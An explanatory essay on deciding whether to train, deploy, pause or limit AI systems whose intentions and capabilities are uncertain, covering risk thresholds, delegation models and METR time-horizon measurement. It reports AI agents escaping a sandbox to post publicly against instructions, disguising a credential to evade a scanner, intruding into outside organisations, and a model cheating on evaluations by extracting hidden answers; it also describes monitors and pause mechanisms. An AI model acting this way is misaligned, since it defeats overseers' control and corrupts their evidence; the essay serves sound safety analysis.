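# Human Decisions About an AI System Whose Intentions and Capabilities Are Uncertain

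## The decision, who makes it, and what they do not know

People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence often have to decide what a system may do before they understand it well. They decide whether to train it, let staff use it or release it to the public, and, once it is running, whether to let it take its next step. They are usually unsure how much the system can do and how it tends to behave without exact instructions. Research on these decisions draws on decision theory, tests of AI models and experiments on how people check the work of machines.

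In a common case, a team runs an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The agent does something nobody asked for, and the team must decide that day whether to let it keep running.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case. The company had built a model to work by itself for very long periods and had given its staff limited access. In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules ask entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have kept it off the outside network. Earlier models had given up at that point,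 but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its entry publicly.

The entry itself was harmless and did improve on the contest's record. But the model may have followed the wrong one of two conflicting instructions, or it may be the kind of system that works around any barrier between it and a goal. We can't tell which from one incident, and the two explanations call for different decisions.

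### Two scales of decision

A human in the loop has one of two rather different jobs. Either the AI system must wait for the person's decision before taking its next step, or the person can stop that step.

In the smaller job, a person approves or rejects one action, such as a command a coding agent asks to run or a payment an AI office assistant proposes to send. That person sees one request and perhaps little of what led to it, may have only seconds to decide, and may face many more requests the same day.

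In the larger job, a person or a committee decides about a whole system: whether to train it, use it internally, release it, restrict it, pause it or withdraw it. At a developer, executives make this decision with advice from safety staff. A firm that installs the system makes its own decision about using it. Governments decide where the law lets them, which so far is not often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, described most risk management as voluntary. It found no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

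Amodei (2026), the head of the developer Anthropic, wants to change that, and sets out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers of the most capable models would have to assess risks when they start training a new model, when their staff begin to use it, and when they release it. The authorities could block any of these steps. The earlier checkpoints matter because a system can cause trouble before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's did.

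The two scales also overlap. OpenAI found that approving actions one at a time was not enough for an agent that works for hours or days. In one episode, the model disguised a credential so that an automated scanner would not notice it. Each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to a result no one would have approved. OpenAI therefore added monitoring of whole sessions, meaning that what the system does is recorded and reviewed. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who investigates and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The user now judges a course of action as well as single steps. Incidents in individual sessions led the company to pause the model for all its internal users.

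AI systems now do part of this work. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model at OpenAI watches the training of every frontier model and can trigger a stop. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), warns that as developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A person can then be formally in charge of a decision but depend on one uncertain system for information about another.

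### Capability and intentions

A system's capabilities are what it can do when it is set up well and trying. Its intentions are its stable dispositions to pursue some goals rather than others.

A system's intentions, as the word is used here, are the outcomes its behaviour keeps tending towards when the setting, the instructions and the obstacles change. This definition does not require a mind with plans and feelings, which the word suggests in ordinary speech. Bengio, Clare and colleagues similarly define even a capability such as deception purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness.

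An experiment in their review shows why the change of setting matters. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so an observer could not have worked out which one the agent had learned by watching it under those conditions. Ascribing an intention in this sense means predicting what the system will do in circumstances nobody has yet tried.

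A system is misaligned when it is disposed to pursue ends that its developers or users did not authorise. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the word more broadly, for any divergence from what people intended, including a chatbot that advises someone to walk to a car wash. Its range runs from ordinary errors, through strategic acts such as exploiting a loophole or hiding information to advance an assigned goal, to persistent malign objectives. CSIS finds that no study has demonstrated such objectives in a deployed frontier model. The narrower definition helps a decision maker separate bad intentions from plain mistakes, such as inventing a fact, which usually shows a limit of the model's capability.

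The danger an AI system poses depends on the combination of its intentions and capabilities. A system with bad intentions that cannot get past a simple check does little harm. A highly capable system whose good intentions are well established is mostly a useful tool, although a malicious user may still use it to do harm. The hard case is a highly capable system whose intentions nobody has established, and frontier developers keep producing such systems.

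Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the gravest outcome, in which people lose control of an AI system and cannot easily regain it: capability, propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. They break the environment down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system can reach, and which actions it has permission to take. Because all three conditions must hold at once, nearly eliminating any one of them greatly reduces the danger. The environment is also the condition that people can change quickly, since a team can disconnect a finished model from the internet even though it cannot choose the model's dispositions.

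Capabilities and intentions are hard to distinguish in practice. OpenAI's earlier models stopped at the limits of their sandbox. They may have had better intentions, or lacked the skill and persistence to find a way out, and OpenAI's account is consistent with both explanations. If they stopped mostly because they were less capable, their good record was never much evidence about what a more capable successor would do.

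### Why the evidence is thin

In mature safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical standard of reliability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give such assurances for AI. Decision makers also have little track record to rely on instead.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists six cases that drew public concern between July and September 2026, including the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the company Hugging Face. One is a release that OpenAI halted, and another is a set of intrusion attempts that investigators would not confidently attribute to any developer. Of the remaining four, at least three happened during tests. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Such events therefore seem rare per run, but test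 runs do not represent ordinary office use well, and nobody can infer a rate for a new model from them.

The limited record available goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues drew on research published before December 2025 and judged that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often lost track of their progress. By July 2026, OpenAI was writing about models whose work may go on for hours, days or even weeks. Their careful assessment had become dated in little more than half a year, whereas legislation typically takes years.

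Test results before release can also differ from a system's behaviour in real use, a mismatch that Bengio, Clare and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". One study in their review compared ordinary language models with versions that researchers had tuned to sound warm. The warm versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks. OpenAI found the same gap when it used the long-running model internally, because none of its existing pre-deployment tests had captured what the model did.

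The system may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This difficulty has no close parallel in the testing of bridges or drugs. The Singapore Consensus treats behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge that safety testing now faces in practice.

People outside the companies that develop AI have even less information. These companies know what went wrong during development and how a model did on internal tests, and they have systems more capable than any the public can use. A regulator with the power to block a company's release would depend on that company for much of its evidence.

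### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems change quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

The team with the misbehaving agent has the same problem on a smaller scale. Acting early risks a false alarm, in which the team holds back a safe system, while waiting risks a miss, in which it lets an unsafe one through. This match between timing and error is only approximate. A hasty measure can also address the wrong problem, and then people bear the burden of the measure and still suffer the harm.

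In 2025, several developers' tests could neither prove nor rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers chose to release the models with additional safeguards, accepting that the extra effort would be wasted if the models gave novices no such help.

This general statement of the dilemma leaves out two things. First, some evidence appears only if people let the system run, however long they wait. OpenAI discovered its model's failures in limited, monitored use, and several more months of the old tests might have shown nothing. Second, the consequences of waiting depend heavily on what happens by default before anyone decides. While a legislature waits, the system usually stays in use and the public carries the risk, whereas a team that has already switched its agent off loses work.

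People also disagree about how much good decisions can reduce the risk. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold one back "when something looks wrong". He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but objects that Amodei asserts the larger claim without arguing for it. He also rates even Anthropic's standards as badly inadequate. The objection matters most for future systems. If it is right, a team could follow every good practice and still face a risk that it ought not to take.

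### Five moves

A decision maker can proceed, proceed with limits, gather evidence, pause, or reverse.

Proceeding means letting the system continue as before, as when an OpenAI user inspects a halted session, finds nothing wrong and resumes it.

Limits change the deployment environment by reducing a system's users or permissions, or by cutting its outside connection. The Insider reports that OpenAI cut its most capable models off from the internet when it resumed training them on 1 October 2026 after a pause. Anthropic is trying a limit on what a model is used for instead of what it can access. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model in research meant to make the next generation more capable. This gives researchers time to study the model, and staff may still use it for security and safety work if they have found it safe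 for internal use. Mynavi News also reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of roughly 60 to 90 days after large jumps in capability.

Deciding to gather evidence nearly always means also deciding whether to keep the system running during the tests. OpenAI stopped its long-running model, built new tests from the failures it had seen, and replayed a set of the earlier situations with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is useful but modest, because the set was small, the company graded its own work, and a model does not always behave the same way when a situation is replayed. OpenAI restored limited access based on these results and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

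A pause stops the system while people decide what to do, and the means to stop it must already exist. OpenAI's Control Room, a central service that must authorize every research task before it runs, can halt a model within 35 seconds of the decision. If a model acts as an agent, the task also needs an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Pauses can be partial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes one in which OpenAI assessed workloads individually, let some resume, and kept many others stopped until it had upgraded their environments.

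A pause does not have to follow an accident. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, and the company will wait longer if its security work is not good enough by January. Amodei distinguishes this delay from a halt to the whole field. In the essay, which KTVU quotes, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

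Reversing a decision means withdrawing a release, restoring an older version, or revoking a permission. It helps only as far as the effects can be undone. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry that its model had submitted, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries built on it, including one by a model from Anthropic. This hardly mattered because the training trick in the entry was harmless. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them, so whoever approves the release cannot reverse that decision.

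## How much risk justifies holding a system back

Nobody can prove that a powerful AI system is safe, so people deciding whether to go ahead with one need to know how small the risk must be. That depends on how bad it would be to go ahead with an unsafe system and how bad it would be to hold back a safe one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a simple formula for this.

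### The risk threshold

Suppose a developer must either release a system or hold it back, and the system is either safe or unsafe. Releasing a safe system gains an amount B, and releasing an unsafe one loses an amount L. Holding back gains and loses nothing, so its value is 0. If p is the probability that the system is unsafe, the expected value of release (the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities) is

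(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is the same as B − p × (B + L). It falls steadily as p rises and reaches zero at

p = B / (B + L)

This value of p is the risk threshold. If the probability of "unsafe" is higher, the developer does better to hold the system back.

Suppose a developer has a new AI agent ready for release, with B = 1 and L = 99. An unsafe release would then do 99 times as much harm as a safe one would do good, and the threshold is 1 / 100, or 1%. The developer's staff put the probability that the agent is unsafe at 5%. This is their prior, the probability they assign before seeing further evidence. Releasing now is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.0, so they should hold, even though the agent is probably safe. A developer who follows this rule in many such cases will hold back a safe agent 19 times out of 20 and still do better on average than by releasing every time.

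These numbers are invented, but the formula shows how much precision a real decision needs. Only the ratio of L to B matters. At a prior of 5%, release breaks even when L is 19 times B, so staff who doubt the figure of 99 need only decide whether an unsafe release would do more than 19 times as much harm as a safe one would do good. The probability applies to a system in a particular setting and changes if the setting does.

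The formula works for small decisions too. If approving a coding agent's command saves a minute, and a destructive command would take eight hours to repair, the threshold is 1 / 481, or about 0.2%. A reviewer who thinks a command is "probably fine" could still put the risk far above that.

The zero assigned to holding back is the least reliable number in the set-up. Patients may wait longer for a drug the system would have helped to find, or a security flaw may stay open. If holding back causes a loss of d whether or not the system is safe, the threshold rises to (B + d) / (B + L). In the example, a loss of 4 raises it to 5%, and the staff could then choose either option.

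The threshold also depends on whose losses are included in L. A developer that collects the whole benefit but would bear only 10 of the 99 units of harm has a private threshold of 1 / 11, about 9%. At a prior of 5%, release is worth +0.45 to that developer and −4.0 to everyone combined. Two people who agree on every fact about the system can therefore disagree about releasing it because they include different people's losses.

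### When nobody trusts the probability

The 5% is a judgement, and the staff may have little confidence in it. Suppose their estimates range from 0.2% to 10%. Release is worth +0.8 if the risk is 0.2% and −9 if it is 10%.

Someone who sticks with expected value averages the risk estimates, giving more weight to the more credible ones. If they are 80% confident that the risk is 0.1% and 20% confident that it is 10%, they should act on a risk of 2.08%. That is over the threshold, even though the estimate they think most likely is far below it.

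Other people would rather not average numbers they distrust, and decision theorists have worked out several rules for them. One is the worst-case rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its result and the best result any option would have given in the same circumstances.

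| | If safe | If unsafe | Expected value at 5% | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −99 | −4.0 | −99 | 99 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three rules favour holding here, but they disagree when the risk is lower. At p = 0.5%, release has an expected value of +0.5, so the expected-value rule favours it. The worst-case and minimax regret rules still favour holding because neither uses p. A person following the worst-case rule acts as if the system were certain to be unsafe. With two options and two possibilities, minimax regret gives the same choice as treating the risk as 50%.

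Unlike the worst-case rule, the regret rule takes account of the size of B. But adding an option that nobody would take can change its choice between the other two. Suppose a third option is to release the agent with all its safeguards off, which would gain 101 if the agent is safe and lose 300 if it isn't. The maximum regret is then 101 for holding, 100 for an ordinary release and 300 for the new option, so the rule switches from holding to an ordinary release.

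Precautionary principles, common in environmental policy, are less exact. In a weak version, lack of proof does not justify ignoring a serious threat. Anyone who acts on a 5% risk already accepts that principle. In a strong version, whoever wants to proceed must first show that doing so is safe. Placing the burden of proof there matters when a developer has most of the evidence and a regulator has little. But the strong version needs a standard of proof. If the standard is certainty, no one could release anything. If it is a risk below 1%, the principle is the threshold formula plus a rule about who must supply the evidence.

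The usual objection to worst-case reasoning is that it forbids almost everything, since any useful coding assistant could conceivably destroy something irreplaceable. Raising B from 1 to a million doesn't change the rule's answer. The answer also depends on which disasters people list, and they tend to leave out the harm of holding back. Suppose the withheld agent would have found a flaw in hospital software that criminals later exploit, causing a harm of 99. Holding the agent back then also has a worst case of −99, and the rule no longer favors either option.

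A defender can reply that the rule should cover only probabilities that the evidence leaves credible. The decision maker then calculates the expected value using the highest credible value of p. With a range of 0.2% to 10%, this gives −9, and the developer holds. If better evidence narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 0.8%, even the pessimistic figure would be +0.2, and the developer could release. This answers the charge that the rule forbids everything, and B again affects the decision. But the rule still depends on judgement, because someone must decide which probabilities are credible.

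Others would keep the strict rule only for irreversible losses, such as a permanent loss of control over AI systems, and use expected value for the rest. That seems reasonable as long as holding the system back carries no comparable danger. If it does, the decision maker has to compare two possible catastrophes and needs at least rough probabilities for each.

A cautious choice can imply probabilities even when the person making it refuses to name any. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) analyses a principal, the person who hands over a decision, who can't or won't say how likely various circumstances are. She chooses the arrangement that guarantees the highest average payoff whatever those likelihoods are. The paper proves that an arrangement is best by constructing a single set of probabilities under which no workable alternative would do better, so her cautious choice is also a best choice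 for someone who believes exactly those probabilities. It makes sense to ask a cautious committee what it would have to believe for its decision to be right, and whether it does believe that.

### Limiting what the AI can influence

People can trust a system with part of a job instead of releasing it fully or holding it back. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) works out how much to hand over when the AI may be either an ally or an enemy.

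In the main example, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients and fail for the other 60%. Treating someone who needs it scores +1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient alone scores 0. Without further information, the best policy is to treat nobody, because treating everyone would average −0.2. The system's designer then gives an AI one more fact about each patient, which also happens to split them 40 to 60. Only the AI knows how this fact relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports the relationship, and the designer treats every group in which, according to that report, at least half the patients need treatment.

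In the best case, the fact picks out exactly the 40% of patients who need treatment, and the AI truthfully reports this. The designer treats them all and scores +0.4 per patient.

In the worst case the fact is just as informative, but the AI lies. It reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the total in the designer's records, so checking the report against that total doesn't reveal the lie. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom benefit, and scores −0.6.

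Fudenberg and Liang judge each arrangement by a weighted sum of its best and worst cases. The weight on the worst case can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned, and then the threshold formula applies. If consulting the AI gains 0.4 in the best case and loses 0.6 in the worst, compared with ignoring it, consulting is better only if that probability is below 40%.

The designer can do better by giving the AI less information. Suppose the extra fact separates just under 20% of patients from the rest. To get the large group treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of it needs treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, which the designer knows is false. So the AI can influence only the small group, and the best case shrinks to about +0.2 and the worst to about −0.2. By the paper's formulas, the full arrangement is best when the probability of misalignment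 is below one third, and the smaller one is best between one third and one half. Above one half, the designer should ignore the AI.

When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the cap works more simply. If 25% need it and the extra fact separates 1% of patients from the rest, even a hostile AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated. The designer sets this limit without knowing the AI's intentions.

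But the cap cuts the possible benefit by the same proportion. In the release example, offering the agent to only 1% of users changes the expected value from −4.0 to −0.04, which is still negative, so the release still isn't worth it. Limiting the share of cases is a good way to bound a risk that is worth taking, but it can't make a bad risk worth taking unless the limited release teaches the developer something.

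Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, look for limits that also improve the odds. They first let the designer fix how many patients are treated, so the AI chooses only which ones. With a 40% quota in the original example, the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4 and the best case stays at +0.4, so the break-even probability of misalignment rises from 40% to 50%. Quotas alone cannot raise it above 50%, because with unrestricted information each unit of possible gain brings a unit of possible loss.

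Restricting the kind of information has a larger effect. In another example, 4/9 of patients would benefit, and the designer puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case. With unrestricted information, the designer should exclude the AI. Suppose instead that the information can identify patients who certainly need treatment but can never single out a group in which fewer than a third do. The designer treats one patient in six. A friendly AI picks only people who benefit, for a score of +1/6. A hostile one picks the worst group it can find, but a third of those patients benefit anyway, so the score is −1/18. The possible gain is now three times the possible loss, and relying on the AI is worthwhile unless the probability of misalignment is above 75%.

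For a team running a coding agent, this suggests thinking less about how many tasks to allow and more about what the agent would need in order to do serious damage. A well-behaved agent benefits a great deal from having the files for its task, but passwords to the company's live systems may help it little while greatly increasing the harm it could do.

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious designer should keep relying on the AI longest in groups whose success rate is close to the point at which treating and not treating are equally good. The designer's own information is least decisive there, and the AI has the most to add. That point is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. It is 50% when the loss and gain are equal, and would be 99% with the numbers in the release example.

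The model makes strong assumptions. Its misaligned AI knows the truth and does the most harmful thing it can, so the worst case is an upper bound on harm rather than a forecast. A system that simply pursues the wrong goal would usually do less damage. Other assumptions understate the risk. The model treats harm as adding up patient by patient, so limiting cases limits harm. But an agent with access to a computer network may need only one case to do serious harm, and OpenAI's contest entry took a single run. The model also assumes that the designer knows how much a piece of information could reveal, which is hard to know when the AI may find patterns that no human has noticed.

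Their designer does not try to find out which kind of AI it is dealing with. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) addresses that problem by studying incentives that would lead an agent to report honestly and follow instructions when its goals and abilities are both unknown. In this framework, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. The work is preliminary and its applications are stylised examples, but the asymmetry matters for estimating L, because the abilities a system has shown set a minimum for the harm it could cause but no maximum.

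### Trusting an agent with one kind of task

People often delegate decisions to imperfectly aligned agents. Investors, for example, pay advisers whose fees they resent, because the advisers know more. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it is rational to delegate to an imperfectly aligned AI. They weigh the accuracy of its beliefs, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the range of choices open to it.

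The most demanding case is universal delegation, in which the principal would let the agent make any decision, and it requires nearly perfect alignment. If she and the agent share the same values, she must trust its beliefs completely: whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she must expect that too. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. Once she knows what the agent believes and wants, it must share every clear preference she then has between two actions. A single disagreement rules out universal delegation, because some possible decision depends on exactly that disagreement, and she would do better to make that decision herself.

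A narrower job requires much less. Suppose a principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Her agent always puts the chance of rain at 60% or 40%. She believes it is far too timid and says 60% only when rain is certain, and 40% only when rain is impossible. At 50 cents, she would expect to break even on her own, but she expects the agent to buy only when it is going to rain, earning her 25 cents on average. At 90 cents, the agent never buys, though she would want it to if she knew it had said 60%. She loses nothing by delegating, since without the forecast she wouldn't buy at that price either. So she can hand over every bet of this kind while disagreeing with the agent about some of them.

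In that example only their beliefs differ, but Herrmann and colleagues give another in which their values differ too. Alice may open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. Opening it would lose her $12.50 on average, so she leaves it shut. Bob can look into a different box, which lets him rule out one of the four amounts. But he values money by its square root, so −$400 counts as −20 for him and $225 as 15. If Alice lets him decide, she gains about $23 on average, so she does better by deferring to him even though he is misaligned.

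Alice should not delegate if she must pay Bob a fixed $50, although Herrmann and colleagues say she should. A gain of $23 less a fee of $50 is a loss of $27, and leaving the box shut costs nothing. Their scoring method counts the losses Bob avoids by not opening the box in his favor, and the fee makes those avoided losses look bigger. Their conclusion would hold if the fee were under $23. The error doesn't affect their theorem about universal delegation, but it is a reason to check any such score against the plain average payoff.

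Access to more options can help or hurt. In a third example, Alice can choose among three boxes and Bob among five. They think alike and want the same things, but Bob's two extra boxes are good. If each box is equally likely to come up, Bob averages 1.9 and Alice averages 0.67. If the extra boxes were terrible instead and Bob had different values, he might open them.

Trusting an agent with one kind of task works in practice only if the principal can keep the agent to that task. OpenAI's staff could not do that once their model had found a way out of its sandbox.

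### What the numbers have to bear

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides are Bayesians, meaning that they assign a probability to every possibility, revise it by fixed rules as evidence arrives, and choose whatever has the highest expected value. They admit that this rarely holds in practice, least of all for AI systems built on neural networks, but they argue that an ideal gives real people something to aim at. They also argue that if broad trust is hard to justify even when both sides are rational and open to inspection, it can only be harder to justify with an opaque machine.

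The second defence works well for the warning about universal delegation but much less well for the encouraging result. To show that a misaligned agent is worth trusting with one kind of task, the principal needs to know which problems will come up, how the agent will behave on them and what each outcome is worth. The conclusion is only a guess if the principal has to guess at these. A strategic agent's behaviour is especially hard to predict, because it could behave well on routine tasks until a valuable opportunity arrived.

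Fudenberg and Liang's approach requires less of the designer, who needs success rates for known groups and a rough weight on the worst case. A hospital may well have those success rates, but nobody has comparable records for a new kind of AI agent.

The threshold formula is the least demanding, since a decision maker only has to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the staff's estimates ran from 2% to 20%, every estimate would favour holding the system back, and the staff wouldn't need to agree on an exact figure. If the estimates ran from 0.2% to 10%, the formula alone couldn't settle the matter. The staff would then have to say how much weight each estimate deserves, or admit that they are choosing to be cautious.

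People can get usable numbers for small, repeated decisions by tracking the results. Herrmann and colleagues ran preliminary simulations in which a principal repeatedly chose whether to delegate and learned from the outcomes, and she came close to the best policy across a range of set-ups. They add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An office can learn this way whether its AI assistant files invoices correctly, but a developer with a new and very capable agent may get only one trial, which could result in the loss of 99.

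## What tests show about a system's capabilities

Developers and outside evaluators find out what an AI system can do mostly by giving it tasks. The tasks it solves set a lower bound on its capabilities. A failure doesn't automatically set an upper bound, because the evaluators may not have found the right way to run the system.

Even a success needs checking, because the answer may have been in the system's training data or the system may have exploited a fault in the test. A system that solves a task once in fifty attempts can do it, but not reliably. That success rate would be too low for an office assistant, but it could be enough for a criminal who needs to succeed only once.

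### Why failure proves little

A capable system can fail a test because its instructions were unclear, its safeguards made it refuse, or it lacked a tool that a real user would supply, such as a way to run code. A system that recognises a test could also underperform deliberately, and nobody could tell this from inability by the score alone. Evaluators call the work of getting a system's best performance "elicitation".

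A few failed attempts also don't show that a system can't do a task. A system that succeeds 10% of the time will fail six attempts in a row 53% of the time (0.9⁶). At the usual 95% confidence level, six failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a 1% rate can matter, because someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

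A clean test result is stronger evidence of safety when the test is better at eliciting dangerous skills. In the release example, the staff put the risk at 5% and the threshold was 1%. Suppose the agent is unsafe only if it has a certain dangerous skill, and the test never gives a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such agents, 50 would have the skill. A test that elicits the skill 80% of the time would catch 40 of them and miss 10. Those 10 would be among the 960 agents that pass, a risk of 1.04%, so the staff should still hold the release. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 90%, 5 of the 955 agents that pass would have the skill, a risk of about 0.5%, and the staff could release the agent.

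### From task results to a time horizon

Evaluators usually want one figure that summarises results across many tasks. The best known is the time horizon, which the nonprofit METR uses to track progress in AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent has a given chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

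METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score (228 in the version it used for most of 2026). It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by very long times than an ordinary average. Its staff use a small practice set to choose the software that gives the model its tools and to fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in the main set, and human reviewers check any run that looks like cheating.

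The last step is to fit a curve to the results. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set it out, METR's original model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β.

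Suppose β is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is one hour. The same curve then gives an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a 99% horizon of 38 seconds, and a 10% horizon of nearly nine hours. A manager who wants to leave an agent unsupervised should care about the short horizons, while someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying should care about the long one. METR publishes figures only for 50% and 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

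An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans. People often mistake it for the time the agent can work by itself, but agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows it well. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

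### When the tasks are too easy

The method needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the two groups bracket the agent's ability, so a model that solves some of the hardest tasks leaves little to mark the upper end. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them in February 2026. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally.

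METR's figure for the next record holder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable with these tasks. The model's true figure could be lower, since the interval starts at 8.5.

A decision maker can conclude from the test result that Mythos Preview probably succeeds at least half the time on programming tasks that would take a person a full working day. If that is enough to justify extra security, there is no reason to wait for a more precise estimate. But the result can't show that the model would usually fail at a task that takes a 40-hour week. Anyone whose approval depends on the model failing at such tasks needs results from harder tests or some other argument.

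The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) introduced this set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for such gaps. Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

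The trend is therefore more certain than any single value on it. Knowing the trend helps people plan, but a rule that restricts a model once its time horizon reaches a certain number of hours depends on the value for that model. If horizons double every four months, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress.

Equal steps on the chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard curve did. Frontier models already have a 50% success rate on tasks much longer than 30 minutes, so this finding mostly affects how people should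 interpret past progress.

### When the system cheats

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. With METR's standard agent software, Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model so far. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

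| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The 11.3-hour estimate measures what Sol achieved within the rules. It may well understate Sol's capability, because it counts runs in which Sol cheated as failures, even though Sol might have succeeded without cheating. Leaving those runs out avoids this error but removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so it is almost useless as an upper bound.

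Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* translates the figure of over 270 hours into nearly seven working weeks. That figure comes from counting runs as successes even when Sol found the answer by cheating, so it is no evidence that Sol could finish a seven-week project. The cheating does show that Sol can find a way around a barrier, and a team testing for that capability should count those runs as successes, regardless of how they affect the time horizon.

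Every scoring rule leads to the same answer about whether Sol can often do half a day's programming. But the choice of rule matters to someone who would restrict Sol only above 40 hours, because the first estimate is below that threshold and the other two are above it.

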